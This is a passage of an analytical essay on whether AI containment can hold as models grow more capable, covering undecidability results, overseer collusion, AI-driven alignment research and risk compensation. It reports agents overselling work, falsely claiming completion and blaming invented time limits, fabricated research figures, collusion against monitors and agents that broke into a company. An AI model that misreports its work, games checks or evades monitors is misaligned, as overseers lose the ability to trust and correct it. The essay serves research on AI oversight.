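*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said unreleased models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully."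 OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

This is a serious report, but it is hard to know how much it adds to the published tests. The sources are anonymous, worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist, and the article gives no results that an outsider could check. A failure to "contain" models could mean that they escape from sandboxes, or only that they ignore instructions. The article says the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. If the sources are right, containment is running into trouble with models that are better than people at some things and worse at others, well before anyone has built superintelligence.

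### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Some people think mathematics has already settled the question. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) claims to prove that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. It defines containment as a procedure that examines a program and its input, blocks the program if running it would harm people, and allows it otherwise.

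The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker. For any program *T* with input *I*, they could build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people only if *T* stops, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful part. Running the harm checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. That is impossible in general, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

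Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a computer can run and takes the state of the world as input. The theorem is correct, but it shows much less about real safeguards than the paper's title suggests.

The result concerns the worst case, because it rules out a single procedure that is right about every program but leaves open whether people can be right about the programs they actually have. The paper mentions about 40 very small programs that mathematicians believed would never stop, though they had not been able to prove it. A group of volunteers settled all of them in 2024, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

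The theorem also concerns a checker that makes no mistakes in either direction. A checker that may block harmless programs can easily be safe by blocking everything it can't verify. The software company does something like this when it lets its agent run only commands from an approved list. Real computers also have limited memory, and people can set a time limit. A checker can in principle compute whether a program will do some precisely defined thing within the next hour, on a given machine with given input, though this may take far too long to be practical.

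The theorem is a poor argument for a ceiling on containment because its proof doesn't depend on intelligence and covers any ordinary programming language. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety. If the theorem showed that containment fails, it would show the same for spreadsheets, so it can't explain why a model with 225 points should be harder to contain than one with 150.

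The same kind of mathematics applies to alignment. Rice's theorem, a more general result, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses this theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. Großmann lists several related results, including one showing that the question is computationally intractable even for simple networks, and stresses that these too are worst-case results, which don't rule out an answer for restricted systems.

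Engineers do verify restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a model's design from the start, including a guarantee that the model always stops after a finite number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence restricted in this way could help with problems like epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but the theorem does not cover usefulness.

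### Can the overseers keep up?

Carlsmith's argument is about people working on their own, and the most natural reply is that they will have AI monitors to help them. Every advance that produces a better agent also produces a better monitor. If containment depends on the gap in ability between the agent and its overseer, rising ability alone doesn't make containment harder.

Carlsmith agrees that containing a superintelligence would require superhuman help, and asks where that help would come from. The overseers could be weaker models that people have good reason to trust, but their weakness is a problem unless many of them working together, perhaps with people, can judge what none could judge alone. The overseer could instead be as able as the AI it oversees, for instance a second copy of it, but then people cannot assume that it is on their side, and the two may collude.

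Carlsmith takes several countermeasures against collusion from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. In one, people plant convincing examples of bad work and check that the overseer reports them. An overseer that wanted to let its partner's sabotage through would have to tell the real cases from the planted ones on its first try, without communicating. Carlsmith thinks such measures are most useful for weaker systems but might help even against a superintelligence, since making escape harder changes what the model stands to gain from trying. He would not want to depend on them. A superintelligence may find ways of colluding that people could not think of or recognise, so preventing collusion runs into the same problem as containing the model.

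The reply therefore works only if at least one capable model is trustworthy. A company that relies on such a model as an overseer has moved the alignment problem from the agent to the overseer. That may be progress, because an overseer has a narrower job and needs access only to the agent's work. But containment then depends on alignment, so it can't replace it.

Another reply is that some safeguards, such as withheld passwords and spending caps, don't depend on people outsmarting the model.

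This is probably the best reason to think containment will weaken gradually instead of failing at some threshold. But people still have to decide which access to withhold, and models can get past barriers, as AISI's models did when they broke into a protected network. A completely isolated model would be useless, and anyone who reads a model's output gives it a way to affect the world.

How much a model's greater ability weakens containment depends on what people want from the model. If it produces only formal mathematical proofs, a short program can check each one, however able the model is. But withholding passwords does little good if the model designs the next AI system or advises on whether that system is safe, because people will act on its answer.

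### Could people survive a model they can't contain?

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, argues that an uncontained superintelligence would not necessarily mean the end of humanity, because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's current arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other states are stronger. Similarly, a misaligned superintelligence could destroy humanity if it were the only one, but if it were one of many, others would work to stop it.

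Barak suggests thinking of intelligence as computing power that people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. As long as defenders have sufficiently more of it than attackers, the balance that keeps order today could continue. Very large attacks may also require disproportionately more resources. For example, killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

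If this is right, there is no level of ability above which a misaligned model means doom, and the danger rises less abruptly at the upper edge of the containment window. Losing control of one model would be a disaster, but other models could limit the damage. Barak's condition is that aligned superintelligent systems have to dominate the unaligned ones. That makes alignment more important, since most of the powerful systems have to be aligned. The balance would also be unreliable if the leading models came from similar training, because they could share the same flaw, and agents can cooperate, as they did in July.

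In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, tries to do without aligned systems. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants zinc that they own, which it can buy or steal. If people can punish theft, it does better to trade. If they can't punish it but can flee to a rival superintelligence, stealing too much would drive them away. If there is no rival, a patient superintelligence will still leave people enough to go on producing, as a ruler who taxes a country every year avoids ruining it. The worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish theft nor escape and the superintelligence is impatient.

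The model shows that misalignment and great power don't by themselves imply extinction. But its later stages depend on people producing something that the superintelligence wants and can't get more efficiently without them, which is doubtful if machines can do every job better than people. Being taxed by an indifferent autocrat is also a poor standard of safety. Both Barak and Thompson are discussing what might happen after containment has failed, so neither gives a reason to expect containment to hold.

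### Does alignment have the same ceiling?

The objection that containment fails against very able models favours alignment only if alignment would work better on them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that it would. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was fairly satisfied with the models of late 2025, but he expected the hard part to come when models did things that people could no longer evaluate.

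Developers currently improve a model by reading what it did, judging whether that was acceptable and correcting the training. When the work is too complex for them to judge, they lose what Hubinger calls ground truth, a reliable answer to whether the behaviour was good. Carlsmith's unrecognisable options pose the same difficulty. An engineer who can't see the flaw in the encryption code can't stop the agent from installing it or adjust the training to discourage it.

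Alignment has an additional problem, because developers want the model to have reasons for behaving well that still apply where nobody can check. Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such training may favour models that gather resources and influence, and a model with lasting aims of its own would have a reason to fake good behaviour so that training doesn't change those aims. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20 to 25%. In late 2025 it was still his greatest concern, and he thought developers had barely encountered it.

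Alignment may still work at higher levels of capability than containment does. Hubinger argues that as models become more capable, judging them by their behaviour will get harder, but judging them by their internal activity will not necessarily. A more capable model can act more convincingly in a test, but it is not clearly better at keeping itself from thinking about the test. In an early example, Anthropic detected Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested from its internal activity. Such readings also help containment, because a monitor can use them to watch a model at work, so they may extend both approaches to more capable models without giving alignment an advantage.

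Developers can also practise by training a hidden flaw into a model, checking whether their methods find and remove it, and using what they learn on models whose flaws they don't know. Red teams do something similar for containment. In both cases, the practice model may differ from the real one in a way that matters.

Alignment and containment differ more clearly in what success achieves. If developers align a model while they can still judge its work, they gain a trustworthy overseer for the next, slightly abler model, and can perhaps repeat the process. If they only contain it, they have its work but still can't trust its judgement of its successor, so the gap in ability between the next model and the best overseer they trust grows with every generation. Hubinger therefore treats containment as a second layer of defence that works for some range of abilities and gives researchers time to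 work on alignment. Carlsmith largely agrees, and expects that anyone building a full superintelligence will need a mature science of shaping AI systems' motivations.

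## Does containment catch work that is poor but not hostile?

A contained model can do harm without trying to get past its safeguards if people ask it for research and act on its wrong answers. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that disaster is more likely to happen this way than through an early AI model plotting against people, and that research on control therefore does little to reduce the overall risk.

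Wentworth uses "control research" narrowly, to mean work that assumes the model is scheming and covers only the first AI systems that can speed up research dramatically. He expects those systems to have roughly human-level ability. He thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that the main hope behind control is to have these earlier systems work it out.

In his scenario, an AI company builds such a system, and its alignment team asks it how to align a superintelligence. The system returns a proposal that looks sound but is wrong. The team can't test the proposal by building a superintelligence, because a failed test might kill everyone. The team has to judge the proposal by reading it, with experience only of much weaker models. They find no flaw, so the company adopts the proposal and trains far more capable models. These models are misaligned, and nobody discovers this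 until it is too late.

The first system doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Suppose the company contained it well. The system stayed in its sandbox, the monitor found that it had followed its instructions, and the red team confirmed it could not escape. The company would have no more reason than before to think the proposal works.

Further checks may not help either. Wentworth imagines a researcher who asks the system to criticise its own proposal and gets plausible arguments with subtle holes, because convincing these researchers is easier than solving the problem. Someone else examines the system, correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, and trusts the proposal more as a result. Alternatively, the system might have learned to please people and therefore argue that the team's favourite idea will work.

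Some of Wentworth's variants have little to do with poor research. The company may never ask the question, or it may simplify a good answer until it no longer works. A reader objected that these are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix. Wentworth replied that managers and regulators find it much easier to act well in a field that people understand deeply, such as electrical engineering. He may be right, but these variants count against most safety research, not just control.

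Wentworth accepts a 2% to 20% chance that an early system schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes from other sources. He gives no estimate for his own scenario. Safeguards against sabotage don't rule it out, but its likelihood depends on how good the models' research is and how well people can judge it.

### How could a safety assessment mislead without sabotage?

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI (2026) develop a similar argument in more detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine that each generation of AI agents helps people study the safety of the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and ask how the assessment could still be reassuring but wrong.

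Researchers can't safely test whether a very capable model is aligned by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests, its internal activity, or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from each result about the real model. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. They compare it to nineteenth-century physics, when scientists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because the first evidence of it could be a misaligned model already in use.

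Suppose an assessment depends on 20 such judgements, each with a 3% chance of an error that nobody notices. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. To bring this below 5%, the researchers would have to make an unnoticed error in fewer than about one in 390 judgements. Some errors would not change the conclusion, but an assessment can be unreliable even if each part is usually right.

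The effect of correlated errors depends on how the assessment combines its judgements. If the conclusion requires every judgement to be right, correlation makes it less likely that any of them is wrong. In the extreme case, where the 20 errors occur together or not at all, the chance of any error is only 3%. But if several pieces of evidence are supposed to back each other up, correlation means a common cause can make them all wrong at once, which is the same kind of failure that defeats layered safeguards.

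Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose the researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that it is. Each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in 4,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a mistaken assumption about how models behave, and that if they do, a scheming model would pass every test. The chance of scheming is then about one in 40, a hundred times higher, even though every paper reported its result accurately.

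People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find. Agents that share training data and weights, the numbers that training adjusts, will share blind spots. They can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

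The problem caused by training may be the hardest of these to avoid. If developers reward research that reviewers approve of, the errors that survive will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. More training against the same reviewers could make those errors harder to find. A company that trains its agents against its own checker runs the same risk.

### Agents that stop early and oversell their work

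Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research describes what this kind of work is like in practice. Besides the failed script and the unfinished conversion, it covers a small research project in which Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study and try some further tests. The agent often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

Greenblatt tried telling an agent to be thorough, then using a checklist, then having a second agent review the work. When the reviewer found something missing, the first agent would blame time constraints that didn't exist. Greenblatt also set up the software so that the agent could stop only after writing a sentence promising that it had thoroughly completed the task, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false.

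The reviewing agents usually gave a mostly accurate picture, so this containment did help. But they sometimes accepted misleading reports, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what sort of cheating to look for. Their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Where the problems were worst, tailored instructions and reviews fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Greenblatt had to use human judgement to design these fixes and expects a general-purpose version to work less well.

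This evidence comes mainly from one person's use of two older models on unusually long and difficult tasks. Greenblatt expects ordinary software work to go much better and heard from some people that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

In April, Greenblatt put the chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it would almost disappear at 45%. Both estimates take into account that tasks will get harder as models improve. But Greenblatt thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick check doesn't help much. Assessing the safety of a new model is one such task.

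### How good is AI research when nobody has the answer?

Controlled studies from later in 2026 found similar problems in newer models. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents 15 open scientific problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, had proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents had these conditions, the original code and data, and no time limit.

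None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the agent had claimed work it never did or given figures that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of the 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none.

The failure rate depends partly on the judging. A paper failed if it broke even one of the integrity rules, and the judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model that did best. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had another developer's model judge 30 of the papers again. That model ranked the developers in the same order but passed twice as many of the papers as Astra had. So favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking, but the figure of 114 is only approximate.

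Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Checks for outright cheating, such as results written directly into the code, almost never found anything. This doesn't prove that the agents were merely careless, since an agent could pick a number from another run because it looks better. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covered eight agents and 100 research tasks, also found more cases of overclaiming (625) than of invented results (125).

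Containment can catch some of this work, because a company can keep the agent's files and check its paper against them. Simply searching the files for each number isn't enough, because that would accept between 87% and 95% of numbers taken from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. People agreed with it on 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers it examined, and most of the others were correct too, so a person would still have to check most of the numbers. The program also can't check whether the experiment behind a number was any good.

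The agents in another study failed mainly at designing experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer them. The researchers who had written the two papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering successfully. They started with ideas much like the researchers' own, but abandoned them after small tests and presented the weak negative results as findings. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

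Here the checks found the problems. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. It is also unclear how much the stricter reviewer understood, since both papers were bad and it might have rejected good ones too.

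Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers who graded the work knew that AI had written it. They had also spent months on the same questions, which made them unusually good at recognising poor answers. A team that asks an AI system how to align a superintelligence will have no expert who has already worked out the answer.

### Was the model not trying, or not able?

Poor work may come from what a model is trying to do or from what it is able to do. Greenblatt had agents build a set of questions that should each have taken several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of one of the steps. When asked to show some of the data, the agent presented a neat sample without comment, but it pointed out the flaw at once when asked whether it saw any issues. It could recognise the problem but either hadn't looked for it or hadn't mentioned it.

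The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested seem to have had a different problem. The researchers found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But the agents did not come up with a better design, even after reviewers repeatedly told them what was wrong. A stronger desire to do good work would probably not have helped much.

A company can therefore ask the model directly about a flaw, or point it out, and see whether the work improves. If it does, the model could have done better from the start. If it doesn't, the model probably lacks the ability, although a scheming model might also fail on purpose. Many cases will be mixed, and Greenblatt often couldn't tell which explanation was right.

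Alignment would fix only the poor work that comes from what a model is trying to do. A perfectly aligned model that can't tell a good experiment from a bad one will recommend bad experiments in good faith. Wentworth's objection to control therefore also applies partly to alignment. Suppose half of the errors in the 20 judgements come from a habit of making work look finished. Perfect alignment would then reduce the error rate for each judgement from 3% to 1.5%, and the chance of at least one unnoticed error from 46% to 26%.

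An aligned model would also admit when it was unsure. If it flagged half of the remaining errors as doubtful and people corrected them, the chance would fall to 14%. But it can't flag a mistake it doesn't suspect. One reader of Greenblatt's post thought these mistakes might be the greater danger, because people notice careless or evasive behaviour in everyday use, whereas a well-meaning model may produce a wrong solution that both it and they believe is right.

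### Does success on checkable problems carry over?

A reader argued to Wentworth that AI models' success in other sciences would be a reason to trust their alignment research. If the models were solving long-standing problems in physics or biology and making surprising predictions that came true, people would know that the models could produce more than slop.

There is already some evidence of such success in alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train ten known faults out of small models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For every fault, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best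 human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts.

Containment worked well in this study. The agents could not reach the hidden test, a monitor read their code before each run, and a separate program scored the trained models. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, but the researchers had not reported any of those 39 as the best. This success depended on having a test for each fault. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards without such a test, and that the study's results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

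Wentworth expects models to make real breakthroughs in other fields and still produce slop in alignment. On hard-to-check tasks, training will favour work that plays to the graders' biases, because it can score higher than correct work.

The studies by Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues fit this prediction, since agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in the first and failed in the second. But the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the second required an original contribution, while the first required only a higher score. The gap may be shrinking, at least for honest reporting. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check of Lee and colleagues nearly twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, though it acted as its own judge.

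Success on checkable problems therefore shows that a model can write code, run experiments and improve on a known measure. If it fails at those things elsewhere, the cause is more likely to be its training or instructions. Such success is much weaker evidence that the model can choose the right measure.

### Could researchers work on slop directly?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, finds Wentworth's scenario plausible and has proposed working directly on the slop problem. When Demski asked language models for help with mathematical research, they often produced proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. Newer models made the same kind of mistake, but it took longer to find. Demski concluded that when a convincing answer conflicts with a correct one, models are much more likely to give the convincing one.

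The proposal is to make models more coherent. A model should use what it knows wherever that is relevant, including what it knows about human values when it writes software. It should follow an argument to its conclusion instead of looking for reasons to support an answer it has already chosen. It should also recognise what it doesn't know. Demski thinks that a model which admits it can't solve the alignment problem is much safer than one that offers a convincing false solution.

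In Demski's story, someone invents a method that makes a model apply its knowledge consistently. If the inventor keeps the method secret to avoid speeding up AI development, a model persuades everyone to adopt inadequate safety measures two years later, and humanity dies out. If the inventor publishes it, AI advances faster, but the model assesses its own safety proposals realistically. Demski admits that the invention is unrealistically good.

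One critic replied that slop is simply what weak AI produces. To produce less of it, a model would have to understand complicated subjects correctly, which is also the main ability today's models would need to be dangerous. Reducing slop would then bring the danger closer as fast as it improved safety research. The critic also asked why a model would have working ideas for improving itself if its safety ideas don't work.

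Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works in the short term and discard those that don't. Long-term effects are harder to test, so errors about them survive. This answer is fairly convincing, and it matches the difference between checkable and uncheckable research. But it doesn't show that work on slop helps safety more than it speeds up dangerous abilities. Another reader, defending the proposal, imagined it speeding up abilities that help safety research by three days for every day it sped up dangerous ones, but nobody has measured the ratio. Demski expects the work to speed up AI in general, but thinks weighing safety against capability on a single scale is too simple. AI companies are racing ahead anyway, and Demski would rather they did so with less sloppy models.

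In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests a narrower version. He argues that AI companies already have commercial reasons to fix sloppy software work, so people concerned with safety should concentrate on conceptual research that is very hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well reviewers catch errors in research. One team would instruct agents to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use AI to help find them. Planting failures is a containment method, and this test would apply it to poor research.

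### Where Wentworth and Shlegeris still disagree

Buck Shlegeris replied that Wentworth's post was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he did not think it showed that control should receive less than about 20% of the effort spent on AI safety research. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to prevent a scheming model from escaping or massively sabotaging research, whatever the other dangers.

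Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control. He and his colleagues had mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes because that was simpler, but they hoped to do more on research. He thinks getting useful research from a model that isn't scheming is a separate problem that needs somewhat different techniques, and he wants people to work on it too. So he doesn't claim that control in the narrow sense deals with honest mistakes. Containment more broadly includes reviewing the work's quality, but review helps only if someone can recognise poor work.

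The two also argued about how much a simple check can achieve. Shlegeris considered a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out. The company could ask the model twice, in different words, and require an explanation each time. He thought that even a model as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would have trouble giving the same wrong answer twice with consistent explanations.

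Wentworth replied that a misleading model would make a natural mistake, or give the answer that most experts wrongly believe, both times it was asked, rather than choose a wrong answer at random. He added that the problem may not be very hard to solve, only harder than asking twice. His objection is stronger for honest mistakes than for lies, because a model that has misunderstood something can repeat its mistake without remembering or coordinating a false story. Small models make such mistakes when they estimate numbers.

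Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement but not debated it. Wentworth expects that scheming by the first powerful AI systems will be unlikely, or easier to fix than the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Evidence from 2026 partly supports both. Agents produced a lot of poor research without any sign of a hidden plan, as Wentworth would expect. But hundreds of agents also cooperated to break into another company and tried to deceive an automated scorer, so developers can't assume that slop is the only danger.

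## Does containment make people careless about alignment?

Wentworth objects that containment misses the failures that matter most. Other critics fear that if containment succeeds against the minor failures, people may stop worrying about the model itself.

A company that feels protected may take more risks, for example by releasing a model it would otherwise have trained further. Containment may also prevent small failures that others would have learned from, or let the company keep them private. It may also use money and staff that would otherwise have gone to alignment.

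### A dam that stops only small floods

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit is mainly concerned that containment may stop people from learning from smaller failures. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Kulveit argues that containment makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is going badly, containment may prevent medium-sized incidents but not catastrophic ones. The medium-sized incidents could have been warning shots, serious enough to change people's behaviour but not too serious to recover from.

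The argument assumes that the world already resists takeover. Kulveit points out that overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is not easy. Most of the misaligned AI systems that containment would stop would therefore also fail without containment, but in public and after doing visible damage. A company that catches such a system internally has strong reasons to play the incident down, and Kulveit expects it to announce only that its safety systems worked as designed.

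In the discussion below the post, Kulveit compares containment to a dam that holds back the floods that come at least every ten years, but not the flood that comes every fifty. People feel safe, so they build houses near the river. When the large flood comes, it destroys more than it would have without the dam, and the dam may burst and make the flood worse.

Kulveit calls the argument mostly a guess and says it "isn't a general argument against boxing". It applies to containment that works on today's models and gives people confidence about later ones. Containment based on formal methods or theory is more likely to keep working on more capable models, just as a higher dam would also hold back the fifty-year flood.

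### Would anyone notice the small failures?

Ryan Greenblatt replied that looking for misbehaviour is more likely to produce useful evidence than not looking. A misaligned model inside an AI company might start an unmonitored copy of itself, sabotage research or manipulate the staff. These actions might not cause damage that outsiders could see. If the company isn't looking for them, it may never find out, in which case there would be no warning shot for containment to prevent.

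Greenblatt thinks escape is the only one of these strategies that might provoke a much stronger reaction if people caught it later. That would require a model able to escape and cause obvious damage but too weak to have a real chance of taking over. Greenblatt finds this combination unlikely, because a capable model would do better to wait.

Kulveit expects a smoother range of incidents, partly because seeking power secretly is harder than doing it openly, and even quite clever models will make mistakes. Kulveit also argues that if only a company's safety team learns that a model tried to sabotage its work, the company may carry on. Aviation became safer after fatal accidents made safety a matter of public regulation, even where experts already knew about the problems. Kulveit's AI example is Bing's Sydney persona, which frightened people outside the industry. Proper containment would probably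 have prevented that incident. Greenblatt doubts that Sydney did much to change society's response.

Another commenter objected that knowingly letting a medium-sized catastrophe happen seems "naïvely evil". Kulveit answered that the post does not recommend creating warning shots. The commenter replied that it seems to recommend not preventing them. In the dam comparison, not preventing them would mean letting today's houses flood because protecting them might encourage other people to build.

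The moral objection to withholding a working safeguard is strong. The people harmed would not have agreed to be harmed so that others could learn, and whoever withheld the safeguard would need to be very confident that others would learn. But a town can build the dam and also forbid new houses on the floodplain, and an AI company can stop an incident and then publish what the model tried to do. Kulveit's argument is therefore much stronger against secret containment than against containment whose failures and near misses become public.

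### Levees, seat belts and autopilots

Researchers in other fields have tested the idea that protected people take more risks. Suppose a safeguard prevents a share *s* of the harm from each risky act, and people respond by increasing their risky acts by a share *r*. The remaining harm is (1 − *s*)(1 + *r*) times the original harm. A safeguard that prevents half the harm is fully offset only if people take twice as many risks, and one that prevents 90% only if they take ten times as many. But there are some kinds of harm the safeguard doesn't prevent, and those rise by the full *r*.

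In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied rules that required features such as seat belts and padded dashboards in American cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the rules. Peltzman used accident trends from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that about as many actually died. More of the people inside cars survived, but additional pedestrian deaths offset almost all of that gain. A comparison between states did not show the same shift in deaths from occupants to pedestrians.

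Later studies with better data mostly reached different conclusions. Leon Robertson (1981) compared fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 in cars built before and after the federal standards, and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied all American states from 1983 to 1997, using differences in when the states introduced seat-belt laws. They found that greater seat-belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

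At a Munich taxi company, the offset did seem to cancel the benefit. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) followed its fleet for three years, comparing cars that had anti-lock brakes with otherwise identical cars that didn't. The cars with anti-lock brakes had no fewer of the 747 accidents than expected, and their drivers braked harder and took corners faster. Accidents fell sharply only after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records.

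James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) suggests why brakes and belts might differ. People are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, and if they have a reason and the freedom to change their behaviour. A taxi driver can feel that the brakes work and earns more by driving faster. Similarly, an AI company knows about its safeguards because it designed them, and it makes money by releasing models sooner. Containment may therefore encourage more risk-taking than seat belts do.

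Levees, the banks that keep a river off its floodplain, are the closest comparison to Kulveit's dam. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the growth of American towns on floodplains before and after levees were built. The land in towns expanded 62% faster afterwards, compared with 29% faster in the surrounding counties. Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared four areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The better-protected areas had grown more in population and had higher death rates in the 2017 floods. Four areas are too few to rule out other explanations, but this is the pattern Kulveit would expect.

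A levee can do more good than harm even if it speeds up building. Suppose small floods destroy 0.4 houses a year on average and large ones 0.6, and a levee stops only the small ones. The levee does more harm than good only once the town has two-thirds more houses in danger than it would have without the levee. If the town would have grown by 2% a year, and the levee speeds this up by about a quarter, as the American figures suggest, that takes about a century. But averages are a poor guide if a large flood would destroy the whole town.

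Supervising automation is more like what AI companies do, and here the offset can be larger than the benefit. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that warned them of problems. On six occasions, the computer failed to warn of a problem that the instruments showed. Students without the computer responded correctly 97% of the time, compared with 59% for those with it. At those rates, if people act on every warning, the computer must catch more than about 93% of problems for people to do better with it than without it.

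Yang and colleagues' detector, which caught 87% of unfaithful reports, would fall short of that. If a reviewer relied on it and caught 59% of the unfaithful reports it missed, 5.3% would still get through, compared with 3% for a fully attentive reviewer without it. But hardly any company has someone who reads every report that carefully, so the detector would probably still help.

More reliable automation may also make people less attentive. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They detected 82% of its failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they did much better.

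In road safety, the offset is usually partial or too small to detect. It can cancel the protection when people gain from taking the extra risk, and outweigh the protection when a mediocre safeguard replaces an attentive person. None of these studies involved AI developers. Harm that containment doesn't prevent, such as harm from wrongly judging the next model safe, corresponds to the harm to Peltzman's pedestrians. If containment makes a company less careful about that judgement, no safeguard reduces the extra harm.

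The lack of monitoring on OpenAI's July tests is weak evidence of the same effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models could have tools and network access. Perhaps the sandboxes made monitoring the hacking tests seem less necessary, though OpenAI doesn't give that as the reason.

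### Did people learn more because the July incident was public?

The July attack on Hugging Face is a single test of Kulveit's claim that people respond to public harm but not to problems caught internally. The order of events matters because other developments were also pushing companies and governments to act. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's own accounts and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

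| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals the hacking ability of its unreleased Mythos model |
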